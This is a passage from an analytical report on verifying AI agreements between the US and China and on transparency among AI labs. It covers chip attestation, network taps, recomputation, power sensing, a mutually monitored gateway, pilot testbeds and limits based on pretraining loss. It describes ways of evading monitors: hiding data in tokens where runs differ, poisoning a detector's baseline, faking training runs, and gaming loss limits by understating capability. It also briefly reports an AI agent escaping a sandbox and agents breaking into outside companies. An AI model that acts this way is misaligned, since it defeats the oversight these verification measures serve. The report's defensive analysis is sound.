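The automatic trigger is a good idea, mainly because states could agree on the threshold before anyone was under suspicion. But it would need careful tuning. Suppose the network checked 500 sites every week and 1% of checks wrongly flagged a site. It would order about 260 needless inspections a year, and members would soon stop taking them seriously. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% would cut the number to 26, but a less sensitive alarm would also miss more real violations. A violation would be harder to identify than an explosion, because a data centre might use more power either for a forbidden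 run or because a new product had become popular.

Much of the data would also come from the states under inspection, which could falsify it. Even if a request for an inspection were automatic, the host state would still have to admit the inspectors. If China ignored a request, the other members would face the same choice as if the United States had made the accusation itself.

The trigger would probably help least between the two largest powers, which seldom hesitate to accuse each other. It would be more useful for a site in a smaller country that neither power wanted to offend or that one of them was protecting.

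### A joint paper from American and Chinese researchers

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve American, Chinese and other researchers (Shih, Song et al., 2026). The paper examines how the two countries could turn general aims for AI into concrete claims that each could check. It treats oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches.

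Inspectors' visits fit best under oversight. A cryptographic demonstration that a log is genuine would be proof, and monitoring equipment built into a data centre would be infrastructure.

Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust, which is the problem the Joint Verification Experiment solved for nuclear tests. In a modest AI version of that experiment, each country could remove some chips from a small data centre, declare it full and invite the other's inspectors to find the gaps. Neither country would need to have a valuable model at the site.

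### Notification is not inspection

The United States and China are discussing something much smaller than data centre inspections. China announced talks on AI as a formal result of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. On 20 September, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

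Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House later that week. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts. The United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. China's account was vaguer, saying that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", exchange views and jointly prevent misuse. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese account still called it AI.

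Bessent described the plans in more detail on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

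Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that used AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) also reports that the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. In the Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for better coordination on AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control. That account does not mention a military pledge, inspection or a session of the November dialogue. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that neither side had explained by 28 November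 how the pledge would work. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue and to warn each other through an alert channel, but not to allow inspections. Lonergan notes that the dialogue and the channel have no verification or enforcement mechanisms and do not amount to arms control. She prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make a dangerous misunderstanding less likely.

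With notification, the sender decides what to report. A government that has lost control of an AI system may have good reason to warn its rival, particularly if the system is about to attack the rival's computers. But a government secretly breaking a limit on training has every reason to keep quiet, and an alert channel gives the other side no way to find out. Notification also sets no such limit, whereas Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the same two countries that would restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training, with verification as a central part.

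Notification can still lead to inspection. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European states, the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union agreed to give notice of large military exercises, but they had no way to check each other's reports. The same states agreed in Stockholm in 1986 to on-site inspections that the host could not refuse. That took eleven years, and by then the Soviet Union had a new leader who wanted an agreement.

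## Monitoring chips and data centres with hardware both sides can trust

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they need instruments to tell what the chips are computing. Those instruments would have to run continuously inside a rival's data centres. The inspecting side could use them to steal the host's work, and the host could tamper with them to falsify the readings, so it matters who made the instruments as well as what they measure.

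### Six layers of verification

A July 2025 working paper by Baker and colleagues, from the research organisation RAND, catalogues the options in detail. It covers large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for months, and draws on published research and 18 interviews with experts. In its account, the verifier must check that the operator did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no undeclared clusters exist. A system is about as strong as the weakest of these four checks, because a cheat will choose whichever is easiest to get past.

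A "layer" is a family of similar methods that could do all four jobs on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Unsolved problems; existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy some of the data passing between chips or servers | Can go onto existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
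| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers re-run samples of declared work | Can go onto existing chips; unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately to the verifier | Ready to implement; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | The verifier questions staff and looks for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents; effectiveness unclear |
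| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal violations | Well precedented; effectiveness unclear |

Baker and colleagues expect that a state could probably get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress, whereas the three that rely on people could start with little preparation. They attach no dates to these estimates. Harack and colleagues class rules on data-centre computing as verifiable after five years of serious effort.

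Several layers are useful because one may catch what another misses. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time. But their failures might well be related, because taps and sensors would probably both send their data to computers that the two parties had secured together. A flaw in those computers would weaken both layers.

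The whistleblower layer is a procedure based on Brin's point about talkative subordinates. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, a company would regularly send relevant staff to an office that the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same length of time so that the employer couldn't tell who had talked. Even someone who knew of no violation might notice that the company had misdescribed their project. The method will get weaker as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will know what a company is doing.

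### Chips that report on themselves

Location is the simplest thing a chip could report. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds for the round trip must come from within 1,000 kilometres. This can help show that a chip is still in the region where it was declared, without revealing anything about the chip's work.

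Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' coalition proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests that updates to firmware, a chip's built-in software, could add location tracking to modern AI chips. But it gives this data only a supplementary role, since the security of current chips probably would not withstand a state. Anyone who extracted the key could leave it answering from the declared address while the chip worked somewhere else. (Proposed laws to require chip tracking have also raised fears of back doors.)

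A more ambitious proposal is for chips to report what they ran. Many chips already have secure boot, which is supposed to let them start only with approved system software. The parties could approve software that signs a certificate for each job, listing the model, code and data used. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties supply encrypted material to a program they have both examined. The chip runs only that program and signs the result, so the verifier could learn that a model had passed a test without seeing its weights.

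NVIDIA, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of this technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues think that chips offer the clearest view of their own activity, because every other method must infer it from outside, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features, and a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

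A secure module could limit a chip's use as well as log it. In one scheme, the chip slows down unless it regularly receives a digital licence, which the verifier issues after checking the chip's certificates. That would let the verifier throttle a rival's data centre, and only the verifier's own restraint would prevent misuse. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which the host's own chips issue the licences and the verifier only observes.

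Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would move such functions into a separate secure device beside the AI chip. The device would inspect data going in and out and check it against agreed rules, which the parties could later update. Early proposals focused on tamper-proof servers that would refuse forbidden work, and later ones on recording traffic. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, argue for verification that protects privacy as an alternative to intrusive government surveillance. FlexHEG research received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, which is very little for hardware that would have to withstand attacks by a state.

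### Tapping the network

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. This copy can support a data centre's claim that it did the work it declared, because the traffic should fit that work. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add taps to existing data centres at several levels, either on the connection to the outside world or on the cables inside.

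The level at which a network is tapped greatly affects what the taps capture. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that this traffic stays on the internal network. Taps inside the building could capture it, but Baker and colleagues calculate that a single one would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. Taps between individual chips would capture the most, though they would require changes to some of the most advanced parts of a server.

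A tap that kept everything would also reveal customers' questions, the model's answers and perhaps its weights. One remedy is to keep only hashes. A hash is a fingerprint, like the one that identifies an approved model, and nobody can reconstruct the original data from it. If the traffic is encrypted, the operator must also keep the keys, or the verifier cannot check what the hashes stand for.

### Following one claim

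Suppose country A tells country B that the chips in one data centre ran only an approved model, which answers customers' questions. With taps and recomputation, the check might go like this:

1. **Recording.** A tap on the outside connection hashes every prompt and reply, and B receives the hashes. A keeps the originals and can't rewrite them later without changing the hashes.
2. **Selection.** B picks some of the hashes at random.
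3. **Opening.** A sends the matching originals and the model's weights to a sealed room. A computer there confirms that the originals match the hashes and that the weights match the approved fingerprint.
4. **Recomputation.** The computer runs the approved model on the same prompts and compares the results with the recorded replies.
5. **Reporting.** Only a pass or fail leaves the room.

B learns roughly how much traffic the data centre handles and whether the samples passed, but does not see the weights or the customers' questions. Recomputing a reply takes less computing time than generating it, because the computer can process the finished reply all at once instead of writing it one piece at a time.

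### Why honest runs differ

The comparison in the fourth step is hard because computers round numbers, and the order of addition affects the rounding. A computer that kept only three digits would get 100 if it added 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, since it would round 100.4 down each time. If it added the two small numbers first, it would round 100.8 up to 101. AI chips split long sums among many parallel units, and how they split them can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

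The rounding differences are tiny, but a language model writes by scoring every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and then everything that follows. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times, always chose its top-scoring token, and still produced 80 different replies. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a correct computation may not match bit for bit. Requiring an exact match would therefore flag honest operators as cheats, while a looser check would let some cheating go undetected.

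Karvonen and colleagues try to reduce that room. Models usually choose tokens with some deliberate randomness, generated from a starting number called a seed. If the operator and the verifier use the same seed, only rounding can make their outputs differ. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. The method detected a cheaper, compressed version of a model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It worked less well on one model when the two sides used different chips and the operator had changed a setting only slightly.

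A cheat could still hide some information in the 2% of tokens on which honest runs disagree. As a rough illustration, if each of those tokens carried one hidden bit, a million tokens in all would carry about 2.5 kilobytes. Smuggling out a 200-gigabyte model this way would take 80 trillion tokens, but sending a short secret message would be easy.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of the noise isn't random. He ran models repeatedly on rented NVIDIA chips and got identical results whenever he fixed the type of chip, the weights, the software, the way the work was divided among chips, and the number of requests processed together. The exceptions came from software that let parallel units add to a total in whatever order they finished. He also wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA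 chips. In a test on part of a small model, all 71 million intermediate values matched the real chip's.

An operator who recorded those five facts could therefore face a strict pass-or-fail check. The rounding errors can also serve as evidence, because secretly adding requests to a batch often changes the last digits of the declared requests' results. However, some changes in batch size did not change Cankaya's results.

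Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary, because real services mix different chips and software. That seems right for a customer checking a cloud company, but a treaty could require operators to record their set-up, which favours Cankaya's approach.

Cankaya tested only inference, the running of a finished model, which is a serious gap because many proposed agreements would limit training. To check a training run, the verifier would take a saved copy of the model from partway through, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether the result matched the next saved copy. Training software is more likely than inference software to add numbers in an unpredictable order, which can prevent an exact match, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek already uses alternatives that avoid this. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could submit code that, instead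 of training the model, overwrites its weights with numbers prepared in advance. Random starting weights and a random order of training data would make this harder, but researchers have tested these defences only a little.

### How many checks are enough

The verifier doesn't have to repeat everything. Suppose that 1% of the recorded segments are false, meaning that something other than the declared work produced them. Each random check then has a 99% chance of picking an honest segment, and the chance that 300 checks find at least one false segment is

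1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951, or about 95%.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre, as long as the records far outnumber the checks. Rarer cheating takes more checks to detect. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who falsified 0.1% of the records. He estimates that about three server processors could re-run that many exchanges in a day for a fairly large model, or at least thirty if they also had to imitate another chip's rounding. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating AI chips costs around 10,000 times as much as using them, so Cankaya's estimate needs an independent test. A verifier could avoid having to imitate the chip by using one of the same type.

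Large violations are easier to find. At the invented site with 10,000 chips, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would use about 8% of a year's chip-hours. If the operator recorded the run under a false label, in segments of equal size, fewer than 40 checks would give a 95% chance of finding it.

These figures assume that the verifier chooses at random, that the operator has committed to the records beforehand, and that a check never misses a false segment. If checks missed half of the false segments, the 95% would fall to about 78%. Checks must also rarely reject honest work. If one honest segment in a thousand failed because of rounding, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time.

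Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the operator recorded all the work. If the operator ran a forbidden model without recording it, sampling can't find it, whether there are 300 checks or 3,000. A therefore needs other evidence to support the word "only" in its claim.

### Looking for unrecorded work

Power use is one source of evidence about what a chip is doing. A chip draws current in a different pattern when it is used to train a model than when it is used to answer questions with one. A clamp around the cable can measure the current without reading the data, which shows when the chip is busy and roughly what kind of work it is doing.

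Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one NVIDIA H200 chip hosted by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. Earlier detectors learned from examples of forbidden training, and some did badly against disguises they had not seen. In one study, detection of one such disguise fell to 43%. Kimpson's detector learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged everything else. Kimpson tested it against five disguises, such as alternating training with inference or running both at once, and it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds.

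It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held, 10,000 chips would set off more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The experiment used a very small model, and Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adjusted the disguise in response to it.

More worryingly, the detector can be compromised through the reference recording, which the verifier makes on the operator's own chips. The detector uses part of this recording to decide how unusual a signal must be to raise an alarm. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recording made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. The verifier would therefore have to control the chips closely while making the recording. Even if the detector worked perfectly, it would support the claim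 "no training happened here" better than "only the approved model ran here", because Kimpson did not test whether it could tell two models apart when both were answering questions.

Baker and colleagues also want to use power readings for compute accounting. This is difficult because a chip's useful output can range from under 1% to about 90% of its theoretical maximum, depending on the job. A high reading doesn't translate directly into a number of operations, so small violations could fall within the margin of error.

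Memory checks look for hidden models rather than hidden work. The verifier fills most of a chip's memory with random data and then asks for the data back. If the chip returns it correctly and could not have stored it elsewhere, that memory could not have held a model. For example, an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. If 140 were full of random data, the remaining gigabyte could hold a model of about 500 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The check reveals nothing about the operator's models, but it interrupts normal work, and it fails if the chip can secretly send the data to a hidden drive. Baker and colleagues say network taps may be able to perform this check. Amodo is working on memory wiping but has not reported results.

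### Whose hardware?

All these methods use devices, and neither side will trust a device made by the other. The operator fears that a tap will be used to steal secrets or sabotage the data centre, while the verifier fears that the operator will rig it to report only permitted work.

Baker and colleagues' first answer is an open design. Both sides would use the same device, keep it as simple as possible and search the published plans for flaws. But the device in the data centre may not match the plans. To check, engineers would have to strip away a chip's layers, of which modern chips have up to 100, and photograph each with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, and it could still miss sabotage that alters the chemical treatment of the silicon but not the layout. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable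 adversary.

Since nobody can install a chip after taking it apart, the parties would take apart a random sample of the devices and use the rest. The arithmetic is the same as for missing chips, so taking apart about 60 devices would probably expose a batch in which 5% were rigged. This protects the verifier better than the operator, because an operator hiding a large training run would have to rig many taps, while a verifier who wanted to steal a model might need only one. The operator therefore needs a physical limit on what any device can send out.

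Another approach is for each side to build its own version of the device. Both devices process the same data, and the parties compare the results. If the results differ, the parties know that something is wrong, but not which device is at fault.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) combines this idea with an optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light in two. The splitter contains no electronics, so no one can hide a program in it. A popular account calls the plan the "Glass Perimeter".

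All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through a gateway, where hardware that the verifier trusts computes the hashes. This hardware handles readable data, which would normally worry the operator, but its only outgoing line passes through a splitter, and the operator compares every outgoing hash with one from its own equipment. If the verifier's hardware tried to send a secret in place of a hash, the two would not match. The transparency is reciprocal because each side relies on its own chips and monitors the other's.

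The gateway also has to stop the operator from smuggling data out. The operator could hide data in message fields that the sender can fill in freely, or in the timing of messages, so the gateway rewrites those fields and evens out the gaps between messages. The new values have to be random, and neither side can be allowed to choose them, so the two sides generate them with a coin-flip protocol. Each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers, and the combination is random as long as at least one side was honest.

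The plan still depends on guards, cameras or inspectors to make sure that no data bypasses the gateway through another cable, a radio or a drive in someone's pocket. Messages hidden in customers' prompts are also an unsolved problem. More importantly, a gateway can detect the results of forbidden work as they leave, but not the work itself. An operator could train a forbidden model and keep it inside until the treaty collapsed. Taps on the internal network would help, and Cankaya and colleagues plan a separate paper on them. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have published only a design.

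MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a whole system built on the same principle. It keeps the small, simple devices that hash and compare data apart from the powerful computers that re-run the work, which would sit in a room with no outside connection. The fallback is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. These proofs would remove the need for the room but are far too slow at present. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a fairly small model.

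Baker and colleagues explain how two rivals could share such a room. The verifier supplies and runs the computers, so it can trust the results. The operator controls the space around them, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and limits how much information gets out. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, but the arrangement still depends on each side's own guards not taking bribes.

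### The pilots

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot recomputation system that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo has published no results from the pilot. Kimpson's experiment, a separate test of power measurement, used a chip that Amodo hosted.

The startup Lucid Computing is running a test bed on servers with NVIDIA H100 chips, inside a research cluster. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* explains that the host is a government-funded research institute whose cluster handles real work. The institute also runs the red team, which tries to defeat the monitoring. It writes the test plan, which Lucid can't review in advance. The two agree on publication rules before testing starts, and the red team is to publish its failures as well as its successes. There are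 no results yet.

That is a better arrangement than letting a company test its own product, and negative results would be especially useful because many of these methods have been attacked only by their inventors. A second, smaller site is available free from Lucid Computing to researchers who promise to publish. The company's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* lists one cabinet in Sunnyvale, California, and does not guarantee any AI chips.

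The field is still small. In May 2026, a workshop on trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew just over 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Neither pilot is yet equivalent to the Joint Verification Experiment, because neither requires two hostile governments to approve the equipment.

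## Transparency between competing AI laboratories

Laboratories under the same government can show each other their work without a treaty or mutually trusted chips, and a few have started to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and in late 2026 each published a measurement that laboratories rarely share.

### What one laboratory can show another

| What the laboratory shares | What a rival learns about safety | What else the rival could gain |
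|---|---|---|
| Test results | How often a model misbehaves under set conditions | Hints about the model's strengths |
| Incidents | Which failures to look for in its own systems | Something to embarrass a competitor with |
| Safety methods | How to copy a safeguard | Techniques that may also make its models more useful |
| Compute used | Whether a training run stayed under a ceiling | An idea of how efficient the other's training is |
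| Access to a model | The results of tests it chose and ran itself | Answers on which to train its own model |

Only access to a model lets the rival check anything for itself. For the other four, it has to believe the sender or find someone it trusts to inspect the records.

Disclosure is mutual when each laboratory shares information on the understanding that the other will do the same. A report to a regulator or an auditor is not mutual, because the recipient has no obligation to disclose anything in return and competitors may never see the report. Publication does not require reciprocity either, since competitors can read what a laboratory publishes without publishing anything themselves.

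### The 2025 exchange of tests

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the API available to any paying developer, and compared them with four of its own models. Each company relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

In one test, evaluators hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it, for instance by asking for a poem whose first letters spelled it out. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 got perfect scores on the easier version. The Claude models also did well when a user's requests contradicted the developer's instructions. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. In tests for invented facts, the Claude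 models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more things up.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no seriously misaligned model in its half of the exercise, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. The summary *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* adds that o3 seemed better aligned than Anthropic's Opus 4 in most respects. Each company therefore published some results that favoured its competitor, which makes the findings easier to believe.

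The comparisons between models are less reliable. In the test of contradictory instructions, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had written to attack OpenAI's models. Claude may have scored well only because the attacks suited other models better. In one jailbreak test, Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions.

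The exercise was more useful for finding blind spots. Anthropic's tests covered some subjects that OpenAI had not made a priority, such as whistleblowing by models. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought standard tools would make another round easier.

However, all the models in the exercise were already on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time it published the results on 27 August. A company that broke a pacing agreement would probably do so with a model that nobody outside the company had seen. Access also depended on goodwill. WIRED reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

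### Private warnings and shared standards

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

This arrangement is mutual disclosure in the strict sense, since members both give and receive information and outsiders do neither. It is hard to judge from outside because the public can't see which warnings members sent or withheld. A company has good reason to share a jailbreak that works on everybody's models, since it may later need a similar warning from another member. Warnings about dangerous new abilities in unreleased models matter more for a pacing agreement, but a company has less reason to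 send them because they would also show competitors how capable its model is.

The White House accord of September 2026 relies mostly on checks within each company. The six signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Mascellino, but the published commitments do not give any of them the right to read another's audit. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Donald Trump called it morally binding.

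### What METR saw and the public did not

Outside evaluators can see more than competitors can, and their reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of how much the public versions leave out. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR had access to non-public material and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR (2026) released its original review and an update in May, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines METR described.

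In October METR reviewed a later report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model will act against its developers' intentions. The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

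Anthropic had also shown METR some examples that it withheld from the public. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A competitor with only the public evidence would have judged the monitoring too favourably.

Anthropic deserves some credit for handing over evidence that counted against it. Still, the episode is a good reason not to rely on what companies choose to publish, even if none of it is false. An evaluator with access can correct a misleading impression, but only if its contract lets it tell the public it has done so.

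### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their loss figures

The exchange over perplexity began on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gave OpenAI's pretraining loss for models going back to GPT-3.5. He wrote that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

Loss measures how poorly a model predicts real text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that comes next had probability *p*, the loss on it is −ln *p*, and the published figure is an average over many tokens. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better for both measures. In this example it is 2, the same as for a choice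 between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when models reached a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). One milestone he thought might let developers pass a common limit was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

Outsiders learned a good deal from the figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Reducing loss from 0.70 to 0.68 would take a company eleven months at the old rate but less than seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to negotiate. OpenAI also included an unreleased model whose lead over its latest public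 one had grown, so rivals learned something about a product they could not yet test.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, asking laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the shared measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they proposed no first limit, body to check compliance, or penalty for violations.

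OpenAI had a reason to want its competitors bound by an agreement. According to Constantin, OpenAI says that one of its agents broke out of a sandbox, and that in September the company paused work on its strongest models "at a real competitive cost".

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, twelve days after Pachocki's. Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind", called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and offered to work on shared measures. But he did not accept loss as a sufficient basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and he thinks it is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

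### Did one disclosure cause the other?

Kaplan's own words are the best evidence that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's. The timing is also consistent with this, and laboratories rarely publish this kind of figure, so coincidence is unlikely.

But Anthropic was also under public pressure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called on Google to publish its scores and on Anthropic to either publish its own or explain why the measure was a poor one. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR hoping that other companies would follow, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" Anthropic may have been responding to this pressure as much as to OpenAI. Both explanations could be true, since OpenAI's disclosure drew attention to Anthropic's silence.

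OpenAI may not have started the exchange, which seems to have been a longer back-and-forth rather than a single offer and reply. Anthropic had published figures in September on its use of AI in research, and Pachocki linked to Amodei's essay on pacing when he explained why shared safety measures were urgent.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its agents had broken into outside companies, and by 6 August Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. OpenAI's report may similarly have prompted the other two disclosures, although each company may have found its own problem independently that summer.

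The exchange of loss figures is therefore modest evidence that disclosure can spread between two companies that both already favour pacing. A reply from a company that opposes pacing would be much stronger evidence. The exchange also did not produce an agreement. OpenAI offered its figures in support of a limit, and Anthropic replied with figures and reasons to doubt that kind of limit.

This sort of openness can also be dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader who knows that a rival is close can take more risks as a result. A competitor that learns OpenAI's progress has sped up sevenfold might pace itself, but it might also speed up.

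### Could rivals check a limit on loss?

OpenAI measured its models on a small sample of text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. Other companies do not have that text, so they cannot reproduce the scores or test their own models on it for comparison.

Even on the same text, the two companies' average losses per token would not be directly comparable, because, as Davidmanheim explains, Anthropic's models split words into many more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 180, their averages are 0.80 and 0.67, and only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.68. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would give both models the same score. This is easy once the companies agree on a text, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026),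 in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could prepare one without much trouble.

Gaming is harder to prevent. Under a limit on loss, a developer that cheats wants its model to look less capable than it is. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Since −ln 0 is infinite, one such token in the test makes the model's loss infinite, so it would comply with any limit. Anybody would notice this trick, but subtler versions may exist, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method is a trick.

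Catching them would require auditors who could read the training code and data. They might also have to train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Publishing a number therefore reduces intrusion less than it first appears to, because a suspicious rival would still want someone to inspect the material laboratories guard most closely.

Reinforcement learning is a more basic problem for a limit on loss. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. An industry-wide limit set at GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have done little to prevent most of the progress up to GPT-5.2. Larsen and colleagues think post-training could plausibly turn current pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

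They also worry that companies under a limit could keep discovering better training methods and save them up, creating an overhang. Capabilities could then jump if somebody stole the methods or the limit ended. They still support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would slow development somewhat and companies could improve the rule later. That assessment seems fair, although it depends on a third party that nobody has appointed yet.

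### Trade secrets

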